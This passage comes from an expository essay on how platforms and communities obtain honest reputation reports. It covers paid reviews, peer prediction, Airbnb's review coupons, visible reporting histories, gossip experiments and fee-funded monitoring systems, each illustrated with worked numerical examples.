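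The best number of reviews can also change as results come in. If the plumber's first customer has a bad experience, everyone else may avoid him, and nobody will find out whether he was just unlucky. A bad plumber who gets a lucky first review keeps getting customers, who soon find out that he is bad. Mistakes about good newcomers therefore tend to last longer, so a site may want to pay for a second review when the first is bad.

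Somebody has to fund the payments. Ideally the site would break even, charge everyone the same price for the same thing, and leave nobody worse off for taking part. Avery and colleagues prove that an efficient scheme cannot always meet all three conditions. Suppose going first costs Ann 7, and her review is worth 5 to Ben and 3 to Carol. The review is worth having, since 5 + 3 is more than 7. But Carol will pay at most 3, and if Ben pays the same price, the site collects only 6, which is too little to cover Ann's cost.

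The site could charge Ben more than Carol if it knows that he values the review more. It could make up the difference with outside money, such as its commission on sales. Or it could collect equal subscriptions before people know how much they will want the reviews, but those who already expect to get little from them might refuse to join.

### Steering people towards untested sellers

A platform can also get people to try something new without paying them, by controlling what they know. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies users who arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option's payoff is the same for every user, but nobody knows it in advance. Suppose the familiar option's payoff is between −1 and 5, with an average of 2, and the unfamiliar option's is between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. The first user picks the familiar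 option because its average is higher.

If the platform publishes her result, the second user will try the unfamiliar option only if the familiar one turned out to be worth less than 0. The chance of that is one in six. Otherwise he and everyone after him will stick with the familiar option, even if the other is much better.

Now suppose the platform keeps the result to itself and recommends the unfamiliar option whenever the familiar one was worth less than 1. A user who gets this recommendation knows only that the familiar option is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average, so he expects to lose nothing by following it. The chance that he tries the unfamiliar option doubles to one in three. Later users are easier to persuade, because a recommendation may mean that someone has already tried the option and found it better. Only a limited number of users ever have to experiment, however many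 there are, so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Kremer and colleagues argue that a platform that also has money to spend should spend all of it on persuading the second user.

The navigation app Waze does something similar. Its president admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. Waze can't do this too often, or drivers will stop using it.

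*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) calculates how often a site can recommend untested products before people stop believing its recommendations. In a simple version of the model, a site might have 1,000 new films, 400 of them good, and its own research might have identified 40 of the good ones. Users will watch a film only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good, so they watch nothing without a recommendation.

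If the site recommends only the 40 films known to be good, it gets no feedback on the other 960. It can also recommend 160 of those to each user, chosen at random, of which about 60 will be good. Half of the 200 recommended films are then good, which is just enough to make the recommendations worth following. If the site added more untested films, users would ignore all of its recommendations.

A site that learns more from its own research can credibly recommend more untested products. Che and Hörner give the example of Pandora, a music service that hires musicologists to classify songs. In their full model, the site should recommend an untested product very rarely just after its release, when users know that hardly anyone can have tried it. It should then do so more often, and stop if no good news arrives for long enough.

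*Beyond the Stars* (2025) still lists the lack of early customers, known as the cold-start problem, among the flaws of rating systems. Steering seems a promising answer, but both models assume that the platform wants what is best for its users, and a company that profits from sales may not. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) gives conditions under which a monopolist's personalised recommendations leave society worse off.

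Steering also only helps gather information, not share it. Waze measures how fast a road is from the driver's phone, without asking him anything. But a customer whom a site has steered to a new plumber still has to tell the site what happened, and has no more reason to do so than anyone else.

### Why a flat payment buys careless reports

In the model by Avery and colleagues, reviewers receive the same payment whatever they report, so nobody gains by lying. But a flat payment also gives reviewers no reason to make an effort. The model avoids this problem by assuming that they can't choose how much effort to make.

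Rewarding people for feedback can lead them to rate things they haven't read. The news site Slashdot gave users "karma" points for rating other people's comments. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports that staff noticed some ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments.

The obvious fix, paying people when their report agrees with someone else's, would discourage complaints, which are already the reports most likely to be missing. If a seller has satisfied nearly all of his customers, a buyer who gets a broken camera will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, so she will earn more by claiming that she was satisfied too.

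### How peer prediction works

Under peer prediction, a platform pays a customer according to how well her report predicts another customer's report. She reports only her own experience, and the platform works out the prediction from her report.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an example about products that also works for sellers. In the seller version, half of all sellers are careful and satisfy 85% of their buyers, while the other half are careless and satisfy 45%. Everyone knows these figures but not which sellers are careful.

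1. Before anyone reports, the chance that a buyer will be satisfied is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 65%.
2. If one buyer is satisfied, the chance that her seller is careful rises from 50% to 0.425/0.65, or about 65%. The chance that another of his buyers will be satisfied is then 71%. If she is dissatisfied, the chance that he is careful falls to 0.075/0.35, or about 21%, and the chance that another buyer will be satisfied is 54%.
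3. The platform picks another buyer of the same seller and looks at what that buyer reported. It scores the first buyer by the natural logarithm of the probability that her own report implied for that outcome.

The table shows the possible scores. They are all negative, but the platform can add a constant to them later.

| First buyer reports | Other buyer reports "satisfied" | Other buyer reports "dissatisfied" |
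|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Dissatisfied" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

If a dissatisfied buyer expects the other buyer to report honestly, her average score from honesty is 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69. If she claims to be satisfied, it is 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75. She does better by complaining, even though the other buyer is slightly more likely to be satisfied than not. Claiming to be satisfied scores better if the other buyer is satisfied but much worse if not, and her own bad experience makes the second case more likely. A satisfied buyer also lowers her average score by lying, by about 0.06.

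The logarithmic rule is one of several scoring rules with this property, which statisticians call strictly proper. Honesty remains the best choice if the platform multiplies every score by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. The platform can therefore choose a multiplier large enough to make careful reporting worth the effort.

A buyer who thinks about her experience and reports it honestly scores −0.632 on average. The best she can do without thinking is to write "satisfied", which averages −0.656. The difference is about 0.024, so if thinking and reporting take ten cents' worth of effort, the platform must multiply the scores by at least 0.10/0.024, or a little over 4, to make the effort worthwhile.

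With a multiplier of 4.2, the platform has to add $5.22 to each score to avoid charging anyone. The payments are then as follows.

| First buyer reports | Other buyer reports "satisfied" | Other buyer reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | $3.79 | $0 |
| "Dissatisfied" | $2.60 | $2.00 |

The platform pays an honest buyer $2.57 on average for ten cents' worth of effort. Someone who writes "satisfied" every time still earns $2.46. The platform could save money by charging everyone $2.46 to take part, but honest buyers would then lose money whenever the other buyer was dissatisfied. That happens 35% of the time, so few people would write reviews on those terms. Charging points would be easier than charging dollars, and Miller and colleagues note that people on many sites seem to care about points.

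### When everyone writes "satisfied"

Honest reporting is an equilibrium under peer prediction, since it is each buyer's best choice if the others are honest. But another equilibrium is for everyone to write "satisfied" whatever happened. If the others do this, a buyer earns $3.79 by doing the same and only $2.60 by complaining. Buyers then earn more than the $2.57 they would average by being honest, without having to think about their reports, and the platform pays more for reports that contain no information.

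Miller and colleagues recognise that reviewers might collude, and suggest several defences. Reviewers could fund each other's payments, so that they can't all gain money at once, but each would still save ten cents' worth of effort by writing "satisfied" without thinking. The platform could also wait until the reports are in before choosing which ones to compare. This makes it harder for two friends to coordinate, but wouldn't help if everybody had settled on the same answer. A more promising defence is to look for suspicious patterns and occasionally send an expert to check.

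Later mechanisms try to remove the advantage of giving the common answer. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of buyers to complain and 20% do, complaining earns a high score even though most buyers are satisfied. Prelec shows that telling the truth under this rule maximises a person's expected score, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

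Another repair is for the platform to pay two buyers when their reports about the same seller agree, and to deduct the same amount when their reports about two different sellers match. In the example above, honest buyers agree about the same seller 62.5% of the time, but their reports about different sellers match only 54.5% of the time, so they gain money on average. If everyone always writes "satisfied", both figures are 100%, and the deduction cancels the payment.

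This works only if buyers believe that honest ratings will earn them more, although few will check the mathematics. In the original method, the platform must also know how often good and bad sellers satisfy their customers. Miller and colleagues would estimate this from past ratings, but on eBay many disappointed buyers left no rating. Sellers can also change how they behave. If a seller treats one buyer well and cheats the next, the first buyer's experience does little to predict the second's, which leaves the method with much less information to use.

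### What Airbnb got for its coupons

Airbnb tried a much simpler scheme, a flat payment for any review. Fradkin and Holtz analysed its experiment, which ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered 654,868 listings that had at least one booking but no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who had not written a review within about eight or nine days of checkout. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon in return for a review. The coupon was valid for a year on stays costing at least $75.

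The $25 coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24.19% to 37.05%. That is a large effect, but most of the coupons went to guests who would have responded to the reminder alone. Out of every 100 guests offered the coupon, about 37 earned it, and only about 13 of their reviews were due to the coupon. Airbnb therefore issued nearly three coupons, together worth about $72 at face value, for each additional review. The actual cost was probably much lower, because unused coupons cost Airbnb nothing. Fradkin and Holtz's best guess is that the whole programme cost around $250,000.

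Other field experiments also find that payments and reminders increase the number of reviews. Fradkin and Holtz cite several, including one by Burtch and colleagues (2018) that combined money with social norms. There is little doubt that payments increase the supply, but the size of the increase will vary from site to site.

### Whether paid reviews are more accurate

Paying for reviews corrected some of the bias in Airbnb's ratings. The average rating fell from 4.48 to 4.41 stars, and the share of five-star reviews fell from 63% to 58%. Most of that drop was offset by a rise in the share of three- and four-star reviews, which suggests that the coupons led some mildly disappointed guests to leave reviews. On eBay, mildly disappointed users had hardly ever left a rating. Burtch and colleagues also found that paid reviews were more likely to describe poor transactions.

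But individual reviews became less reliable. When Fradkin and Holtz compared paid and unpaid reviews with the same number of stars, the paid ones came from guests who had had worse experiences. Guests who write reviews to get a coupon may be less careful, or may feel they owe Airbnb something nice, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The coupons also changed who wrote reviews. Reviewed stays in the coupon group cost $606 on average, against $639 in the other group, and were slightly shorter. Fradkin and Holtz think the coupon appealed mainly to travellers on a budget. The flat payment brought in more of the middling opinions that volunteers leave out, but many guests with very bad stays still wrote nothing, and the share of one-star reviews did not rise.

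It may also matter who pays. Fradkin and Holtz cite several studies of rebates from sellers, including Cabral and Li (2015), on eBay, and Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. A rebate from a seller could make buyers reluctant to criticise him, even if he has promised to pay whatever the review says.

On the other hand, a seller's decision to offer a rebate can be informative. Suppose a typical review would earn a good seller an extra $3 in future profit but cost a bad seller $3. A good seller who pays buyers $1 per review gains $2, whereas a bad seller who does so loses $4. Only good sellers will make the offer, so buyers can learn something from it before anyone has written a review. Li, Tadelis and Zhou examined this kind of signal on Taobao. The signal works only if buyers get the money whatever they write and don't soften their reviews in return, since otherwise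 bad sellers could profit from rebates too.

### Whether the extra reviews help later buyers

Airbnb's extra reviews had little effect on bookings, nights sold or revenue. In the 120 days after the guest checked out, listings in the coupon group had 3.71 bookings on average, compared with 3.67 in the other group. The coupon group's bookings were about 1% shorter, so listings in both groups averaged about 15 nights sold and $1,640 in revenue.

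There was no sign that the additional reviews helped later guests find places that suited them better. These guests complained to Airbnb equally often in both groups, and those who had stayed at listings in the coupon group booked slightly fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year (5.51 instead of 5.59). Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign that guests were slightly less satisfied, and suspect that inflated reviews were partly to blame.

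Some of the reasons are specific to Airbnb. It showed a listing's average rating only after three reviews and rounded it to the nearest half star, so one extra rating could rarely make a visible difference. A listing can also be rented to only one party at a time, which limits how much a good review can increase its sales.

The most important reason is probably that these listings would soon have had a review anyway. By August 2016, 78.4% of listings in the coupon group had at least one, compared with 72.8% of the others. The median time to a first review differed by only six days. Paying for reviews might do more in a market where they arrive slowly.

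Airbnb also got more reviews without paying for them, by hiding reviews until both the guest and the host had written one. But *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* reports no reduction in adverse selection, where guests book bad listings because they can't tell them from good ones.

The coupons also did nothing for the sellers who most needed help, those whom nobody would book, because a listing could enter the experiment only after someone had booked it without seeing a review. Fradkin and Holtz contrast the programme with an experiment by Pallais (2014), who hired new workers in an online labour market and then reviewed them, which greatly increased later demand for their work. Her approach is closer to what Avery and colleagues had in mind, since it pays for the trial as well as the report. It is also more expensive, because someone has to pay the workers' wages.

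## Can being known as someone who reports repay the cost?

A platform can also reward reviewers without money, by letting sellers see how often a buyer leaves reviews. If the camera seller sees that a buyer reviews every purchase, he knows that cheating her will probably lose him later customers, so he has more reason to send her a working camera. The two minutes she spends writing a review then help protect her own next purchase as well as other people's.

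Suzuki and Kimura prove that reporting never leaves the reporter better off, but they assume that it has no effect on how others treat her. That assumption fails if everyone can see who reports. Even if she never meets the same seller twice, she can return to the same market, where the next seller can look up whether she reported after earlier purchases.

### What a reporter gets back

*Giving Gossips Their Due* models when better treatment from sellers covers a buyer's cost of reporting. In each period, every buyer meets a random seller. The buyer pays, and the seller decides whether to deliver what he promised. Only the buyer sees the result, and she can then pay to report it. Her reputation shows whether she has been reporting, but not what she wrote.

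Suppose a working camera is worth $100 to a buyer and sells for $60. Supplying it costs the seller $30 more than supplying a worthless one, and a report takes $2 worth of effort. Let δ be the weight people give to their next trade compared with today's. At δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next trade is worth 90 cents now.

A buyer who always reports gains 100 − 60 − 2 = $38 per purchase. Under the harshest penalty, no seller deals with her again after she skips a report. Skipping therefore saves her $2 now but loses her $38 on every later purchase, a loss worth 38 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Reporting is more profitable if δ is more than 2/40, or 5%. If every buyer reports, a seller who cheats gains an extra $30 now but loses $30 on every later sale, so honesty is more profitable if δ is more than 50%.

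The buyer and the seller each need a large enough share of the gains. At a price of $99, the buyer would gain only $1 from an honest sale and would not spend $2 to keep her reputation. At $31, the seller would earn only $1 from each honest sale and would be tempted to cheat unless he was very patient. Gazzale shows that some price works for both if the seller's $30 cost and the buyer's $2 cost add up to less than δ times the value of the camera.

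Someone also has to penalise the silent buyers. In Suzuki and Kimura's simulations, checking on the observers lowered a player's own payoff, and nobody had a reason to do it. An auction site already knows which sales received no rating, so it can record who stayed silent at almost no expense. The seller already has a reason to cheat a silent buyer, because sending her a worthless camera saves him $30.

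The model needs some odd rules for this to work. If a seller cheats a buyer with a poor reputation for reporting, the community must ignore her complaint, because the rules call for him to cheat her. In some versions she can restore her reputation, but only by paying several sellers who she knows will send her nothing, which few real buyers would do.

### Reporting one purchase in seven

Buyers don't have to report every purchase. Suppose a buyer keeps her good name by reporting once every seven purchases, and different buyers' deadlines fall at different times. She will put off the report until the last purchase before her deadline. A seller who doesn't know her deadline faces a one-in-seven chance that she will report him. That is enough to keep him honest if δ is above 87.5%, and it cuts the buyer's average cost from $2 to about 29 cents per purchase. Paul Resnick suggested a simpler version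 to Gazzale, in which the site picks one purchase in seven at random and tells the buyer she must report it.

As buyers become more patient, each can report less often, and the average cost of reporting per period falls towards zero. But the market must have enough buyers. If there are only 10 and each reports once in 100 periods, nobody reports in at least 90 of those periods, and a seller might learn when it is safe to cheat.

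Rarer reports also do some harm when honest sellers can have bad luck. Suppose careful packing costs $20 and raises the chance that a $100 item arrives intact from 10% to 90%, and buyers pay 60% of what they expect the item to be worth. In the equilibrium Gazzale studies, sellers always pack carefully if their last rating was good. If it was bad, they do so only some of the time, and buyers pay them less. Solving the model's equations with δ at 0.95 gives careful packing in 90.2% of sales if every buyer reports, and in 89.3% if half do.

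The paper's formula implies that this equilibrium would already have broken down if only half of buyers reported. The formula seems to be wrong, because it doesn't account for ratings lasting longer when reports are rare. Kim and Murase found the same offsetting effect in the donation game.

### Sellers who can see which buyers stay silent

Gazzale and Khopkar (2011), in *Remain silent and ye shall suffer*, tested this idea in laboratory markets where leaving feedback was costly. Sellers in some markets could check a buyer's history of leaving feedback before deciding whether to ship, while sellers in the others had no information about it.

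Sellers used the histories as the model predicts, shipping less often to buyers who had no reputation for sharing information. *Provision, Interpretation and Effects of Feedback in Reputation Systems* (Khopkar, 2008) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that making the histories visible led buyers to give more feedback.

But Khopkar found no increase in trust, trustworthiness or gains from trade in the market as a whole. The working paper, *Remain Silent and Ye Shall Suffer* (Gazzale and Khopkar, 2008), does report that, other things being equal, histories made buyers more trusting by reducing the amount of missing feedback. The published version, however, reports that among experienced participants the histories did not raise sellers' trustworthiness and may have lowered it.

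The likely reason is that these markets already had enough reports. Buyers paid to leave feedback, especially negative feedback, even when sellers couldn't see their histories, and this kept most sellers honest. Making the histories visible could therefore do little to improve honesty, and it let sellers see which buyers they could safely cheat.

In the camera example at δ = 0.9, a seller who can't tell buyers apart stays honest as long as about 11% of them report. If 20 buyers in 100 report out of civic duty, they protect the other 80 as well. Once sellers can see who the 20 are, they can cheat the 80. Those 80 can win back the honest treatment they used to get free by reporting, but this costs each of them $2 per purchase.

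If only 5 buyers in 100 reported voluntarily, sellers who couldn't tell buyers apart would cheat everyone. Letting sellers see buyers' reporting histories would protect those 5 and give the other 95 a reason to report too. So the mechanism should help most where volunteers supply too few reports to deter cheating. Volunteers supplied enough in the laboratory markets, and they may have on eBay, where buyers rated more than half of their purchases.

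### Why people gossip so freely

People seem to need much less encouragement to gossip than to write ratings. In *Who Gossips and How in Everyday Life?*, Robbins and Karan (2019) used recordings of conversations to estimate that people spend about 52 minutes a day gossiping. But about three-quarters of this gossip was neutral, so much of it would not help anyone decide whom to trust.

People known as gossips might gain the same benefit as people known as reviewers. Pan, Hsiao, Nau and Gelfand (2024) simulate this in *Explaining the evolution of gossip*. In their model, gossip spreads information about reputations, so more people base their behaviour on what they have heard about others. A bad reputation then does more harm, so people treat gossipers well. Gossipers therefore do better than others and become more common, which spreads still more information.

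The simulation shows that better treatment could make gossip spread, but not that this is why people gossip. People gossiped readily without the prospect of better treatment in an experiment reported in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014). The 216 participants played in groups of four. In each round, each person received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. Everyone then joined a new group, and no two people met twice in the same game.

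Participants played six rounds of each of three games. In the basic game, they could not communicate. After each round of the gossip game, they could send a free note about one of their partners to that person's next group. In the third game, the notes' recipients could also vote to exclude someone from the coming round.

| Game | Chances to send a note that people used | Average contribution in round 1 (out of 10) | Average total contribution (out of 60) |
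|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 4.9 | 17.5 |
| Gossip | 85% | 6.0 | 29.8 |
| Gossip with exclusion | 82% | 6.8 | 42.9 |

Participants gave more in the first round of the gossip games, before anyone had received a note. This supports one part of the argument, that people behave better when others may report them. But everyone could send notes, so nobody had a reason to treat one partner better than another. Senders also would not meet the person they described again, so a note couldn't protect them from that person. Participants still used more than four-fifths of their chances to send notes, and wrote most about people who had contributed less than the rest of their group.

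Their motives may have been partly emotional. In an earlier paper, *The Virtues of Gossip* (2012), Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues report that people who saw someone behave selfishly felt bad, wanted to warn a potential victim, and felt better after doing so. The most generous people were the most willing to send a warning, even at a cost to themselves. Kamei and Putterman's students also paid to report defectors when they had nothing to gain.

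The difference between gossip and ratings may therefore be mostly in the money or effort they require. The notes were free, and people sent them slightly more often than the York students made free reports. Most of the York students stopped reporting when they were charged for it, even though the charge was less than a penny. Someone who mentions a dishonest builder over lunch is already talking to a friend and may enjoy telling the story, but she would have to stop what she was doing to write a review.

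### Badges and comparisons

Platforms can also reward reporters with status. Yelp, a review site, gives some of its active reviewers an "Elite" badge that anyone can see on their profiles. The badge could motivate a reviewer because businesses that know she has it treat her well, as in Gazzale's model, or because she simply enjoys having it. Only the first motive depends on businesses recognising her when she comes in.

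People also respond to comparisons that nobody else sees. In *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2010) describe a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They told users how many films the median user had rated. Users below the median then rated 530% more films per month, while those above it rated 62% fewer. Film studios can't treat frequent reviewers better, so the increase can't be explained by users seeking better treatment from studios that fear bad reviews.

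The percentages don't show the effect on the total supply, because people below the median may have been rating very few films. Suppose one user rates 2 films a month and another rates 40. A 530% increase takes the first to 12.6 and a 62% fall takes the second to 15.2, so their combined total falls from 42 ratings to about 28. A site could avoid this loss by sending the comparison only to people below the median.

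Rewards based on the number of reviews can also direct effort to the wrong places, because the thousandth "Great transaction" comment counts as much towards a badge as the first warning about a cheat. Unpaid reviewers seem to direct their effort better. Hui and colleagues find that when an eBay seller with a good record receives a negative rating, later buyers become more likely to rate him, especially if their own experience was bad. Another report is most useful in these cases. A badge could likewise give more credit for reviewing sellers who have few ratings or whose recent ratings disagree.

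### Whether visible reporters learn and tell the truth

A seller who knows that a customer will review him may treat her better than his other customers. Sellers in Gazzale and Khopkar's experiment did this, and Gazzale notes that many restaurant critics hide their identity for this reason. Reports by known reviewers can therefore mislead people even when every report is true. Suppose half of a seller's customers are known reviewers, and he delivers what he promised to 95% of them and to 60% of the silent buyers. His reviews will suggest that 95% of customers are satisfied, when the true figure is 77.5%.

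An anonymous reviewer sees how the seller treats ordinary customers, so her report is more useful, but she gets no better service in return. Someone who watches others carefully but has no record of reporting what she sees gets no better treatment either. Visible reporting therefore rewards people for sharing information but gives them little reason to gather it.

Gazzale's mechanism also gives reporters no reason to be truthful. Sellers see only whether a buyer reports, so a buyer who writes "satisfied" every time earns the same reputation as one who reports truthfully. Gazzale assumes that buyers who have nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth. *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games* (Barton 2026) casts doubt on this assumption by proving that if people have even slightly private preferences, it is irrational for them to act on private information that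 does not affect their own payoff. A buyer who finds praise slightly quicker to write than criticism would then praise every seller, and her reports would contain no information.

Anger may solve part of this problem. If a buyer enjoys exposing someone who cheated her, what he did affects her payoff, so Barton's result no longer applies. Mildly disappointed buyers have no such motive, and on eBay they hardly ever left a rating. A site could also combine visible reporting with peer prediction, which does reward accuracy.

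Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will any gossip do*, observed a fair amount of inaccurate gossip among people playing trust games, but found that gossip could promote trust without being perfectly accurate. This suggests that reports may still be useful with occasional errors, but not that they would be useful on a site where everyone writes "satisfied" to keep a badge.

Publishing the ratings that buyers have given lets sellers see who is willing to criticise, but it also gives buyers a reason to choose ratings that influence how sellers treat them. eBay made this possible in January 2004, when it let members view all the feedback a trader had left for others. A seller may think it safe to cheat a buyer who has only ever praised sellers, and may not bother trying to please one who always complains. A buyer therefore does best with a mixed record, whether or not it matches her experience.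 Gazzale points to work by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showing that the wish to build a good record can sometimes defeat the purpose of a reputation system.

eBay's list also left out the sales that a buyer had not rated. Ten ratings could mean that she had rated all of her 10 purchases or only 1% of 1,000, and a seller could make only a rough guess at which.

Showing what a buyer wrote also exposes her to the kind of retaliation that Bolton and colleagues found on eBay. A site could avoid much of this by publishing the share of purchases each buyer has rated and hiding her individual ratings. Sellers would know that she reports, but would find it hard to tell which complaint was hers. The published share would still do little for someone who buys one camera and never returns, since she will make no later purchase on which sellers could treat her better.

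## Can fees and specialised monitors sustain the supply?

A buyer who will never return to an auction site gains nothing from being known as someone who reports. But the site can charge her a fee to pay a monitor, a specialised person or organisation that gathers reputation information and supplies it to users. Suppose it takes an hour, worth $20, to find out whether a seller is honest, and 1,000 buyers want to know. Investigating separately would take $20,000 worth of their time, whereas a fee of 2 cents each would cover one monitor who investigates and shares the answer with them all.

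This saving underlies Kenneth Arrow's remark, quoted by Nakamura and Dieckmann, that only some members of a society need to acquire information. In *Information and Economic Behavior*, Arrow also described organisations as a way to economise on acquiring information, though one with its own coordination costs.

The monitor also has trouble collecting fees, because one subscriber can easily forward the answer to the other 999. A fee therefore works only if people who don't pay lose something. In one model they lose other people's help, and in another they lose access to the records.

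### Refusing to help people who do not pay

Sasaki and colleagues model a very large population with a single assessment system, which judges every donor and shares its verdicts with all discriminators. Running the system requires a fee *k* from each user. People follow one of four strategies:

- Paying discriminators pay the fee, help good recipients and refuse bad ones.
- Evading discriminators treat recipients in the same way but do not pay.
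- Cooperators help everyone and do not pay.
- Defectors help nobody and do not pay.

If nobody checks who has paid, evaders keep earning *k* more than payers, so payers die out and the system runs out of money. Discriminators then no longer know whom to refuse, and cooperation ends.

Sasaki and colleagues' remedy is to add a second label. Before each donation game, the system labels people "nice" if they have paid and "nasty" if they haven't. Discriminators then help only recipients who are both good and nice. Refusing a nasty person counts as justified, so it doesn't hurt the discriminator's own reputation.

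The table shows what one person would earn per round with each strategy if everyone else were a paying discriminator. The values come from the model's equations, applied to the paper's main example, in which *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1, the fee is 0.3, attempts to help fail 1% of the time, and the system uses simple standing.

| Strategy | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paying discriminator | 0.19 | 0.19 |
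| Evading discriminator | 0.49 | −0.98 |
| Cooperator | 0.48 | −0.99 |
| Defector | 0.01 | 0 |

Without labels, an evader earns 0.30 more than a payer. With labels, she still bears the cost of helping others but gets no help herself. The best alternative to paying is now to be a defector, who earns 0. A population of payers is therefore stable if payers earn more than that, which requires

(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *k* > 0,

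where *e* is the chance of failing to help by mistake. The same condition applies under stern judging. In the example, the first term is 0.49, so payers are stable at any fee below that.

Payers still have to become common first. In the example, they take over in about 61.5% of all possible starting mixes of the four strategies. If a population starts with only payers and defectors, about 61% must be payers, because otherwise payers meet too few helpers to recover the fee. Payers have an easier start if there are also evaders, who help payers but get no help from other discriminators. A society that starts with nearly all defectors stays that way. The 61.5% figure gives every starting mix equal weight, so it is not the probability that payers would take over in a real society.

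### Who checks that people have paid?

Sasaki and colleagues assume the labels are free and always correct. This matters because in Suzuki and Kimura's simulations, checking on the observers failed as soon as it cost anything. But it is easier to check that someone has paid a fee than that she has watched her neighbours carefully. Whoever collects the money needs a list of payers anyway, and Sasaki and colleagues compare the arrangement to automatic utility payments.

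The labels don't have to be perfect. The paper's supplement extends the stability condition to allow for labelling errors. With the numbers above, payers do better than non-payers until the system mislabels about 23% of people.

The system doesn't have to check everyone, either. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, model an institution that audits people at random and gives a bad reputation to anyone it finds has not paid its fee, which they call a tax. They calculate that rational people would pay at most what they gain from having the institution. If nobody would cooperate without it, this is *b* − *c* times the share of people with a good reputation. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and errors in 2% of judgements, the maximum is 4 × 0.98 = 3.92 per round.

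Kessinger and Plotkin prove that discriminators who evade the tax cannot spread if the chance of an audit is higher than the tax divided by this maximum. For example, if the tax is 0.39, or 10% of the maximum, the institution can stop them from spreading by auditing slightly more than 10% of people each round. Someone caught evading loses a round of help, which is worth more to her than even the highest tax. The model does not include the cost of the audits.

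Neither stability condition depends on what the service costs to run. An institution with no rivals could charge far more than its costs and keep nearly all the gains from cooperation.

This also follows from an earlier model that used the same threat. In Panchanathan and Boyd's *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), members of a group first decide whether to pay *C* towards a joint project. Then, in each of many rounds, one member needs help and the others decide whether to give it. "Shunners" pay for the project and never help anyone who did not. They are stable against defectors if

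((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *we*) > *C*,

where *n* is the size of the group and *w* is the chance of another round. With *n* = 100, *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *e* = 5% and 20 rounds on average, the left side is about 17.9, so shunning can enforce a contribution of almost that much. The value of the project appears nowhere in the condition. As Panchanathan and Boyd point out, the threat can even sustain a project that costs people more than it is worth.

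Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone already knows everyone else's history. Sasaki and colleagues drop this assumption and, in effect, make the reputation system the joint project. They also include second-order free-riders, whom they call evading discriminators. Fowler objected in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* that Panchanathan and Boyd left such people out, and that cooperation unravels if people who defect in the second stage can enter. Sasaki and colleagues' four strategies do not include someone who pays the fee and then never helps, but she would be no threat, because the system would give her a bad reputation and she would lose nearly 0.3 per round.

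### People who pay but ignore the labels

Someone who pays but still helps non-payers is more dangerous. As long as everyone pays, she behaves exactly like other payers and earns the same, so people like her can become common by chance. In the example, someone whom all discriminators will help receives about 1.47 per round. Once more than about 80% of discriminators ignore the labels, an evader loses less than 0.3 in help, which is less than the fee she saves, so evading becomes profitable again.

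Sasaki and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that mistakes can prevent this. If the system sometimes labels a payer nasty, discriminators who respect the labels refuse to help him and save *c*, which presumably gives them a slightly higher payoff. In the same way, occasional errors protect Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners from people who help everyone.

Ignoring the labels also makes it hard to introduce a fee. Panchanathan and Boyd show that a few shunners cannot get established in a population that already helps according to reputation but doesn't care who paid for the project. A shunner refuses to help people who didn't pay but whom everyone else considers good, so the others soon refuse to help her. Shunners can overcome this only if they meet each other much more often than they would by chance. The longer the group stays together, the more help a lone shunner loses. A community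 that already cooperates using free gossip may therefore struggle to start charging for better information, even if everyone would gain from it.

### Monitors that compete for clients

In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, every discriminator pays one of two monitors for information. People who don't pay get none, so nobody has to punish them. Unlike Sasaki and colleagues' model, this one has no evaders, but only because it assumes that clients never pass on what they learn.

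Each monitor chooses a fee β and the share *q* of interactions that it observes. The cost of observation rises steeply as *q* approaches 1. With the values that Nakamura and Dieckmann mostly use, and with *c* set to 1, observing half of all interactions costs a monitor 0.01, observing 90% costs 0.09 and observing 99% costs 0.99. When a monitor doesn't observe an interaction, it invents a verdict at no cost. If 90% of players currently have a good reputation, an invented verdict is good 90% of the time.

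Clients never find out which verdicts are real, but they can compare results:

1. From time to time, one monitor slightly changes its fee or the share of interactions it observes.
2. Clients see whether that monitor's clients are now doing better or worse than the other's, and vote for the monitor they prefer.
3. The monitors work out how much each would earn if clients moved as they voted, and the one that expects to earn less tends to copy the other before anyone leaves.

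Monitoring can develop in this model even when there is none at the start. Nakamura and Dieckmann began some simulations with no fee, no observation and a population of discriminators and defectors, with *b* = 10 and errors in 10% of judgements. Under both simple standing and stern judging, monitoring and cooperation became established when half the players were discriminators, but not when 30% were.

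Competition also limits the fee, which always settles at 1/α. Here α measures how strongly clients favour the monitor whose clients do better. When α is 10, the fee settles at 0.1, and a monitor whose clients earn 0.1 more per round gets 73% of the votes. When α is 100, the fee settles at 0.01, and the same monitor gets nearly all the votes.

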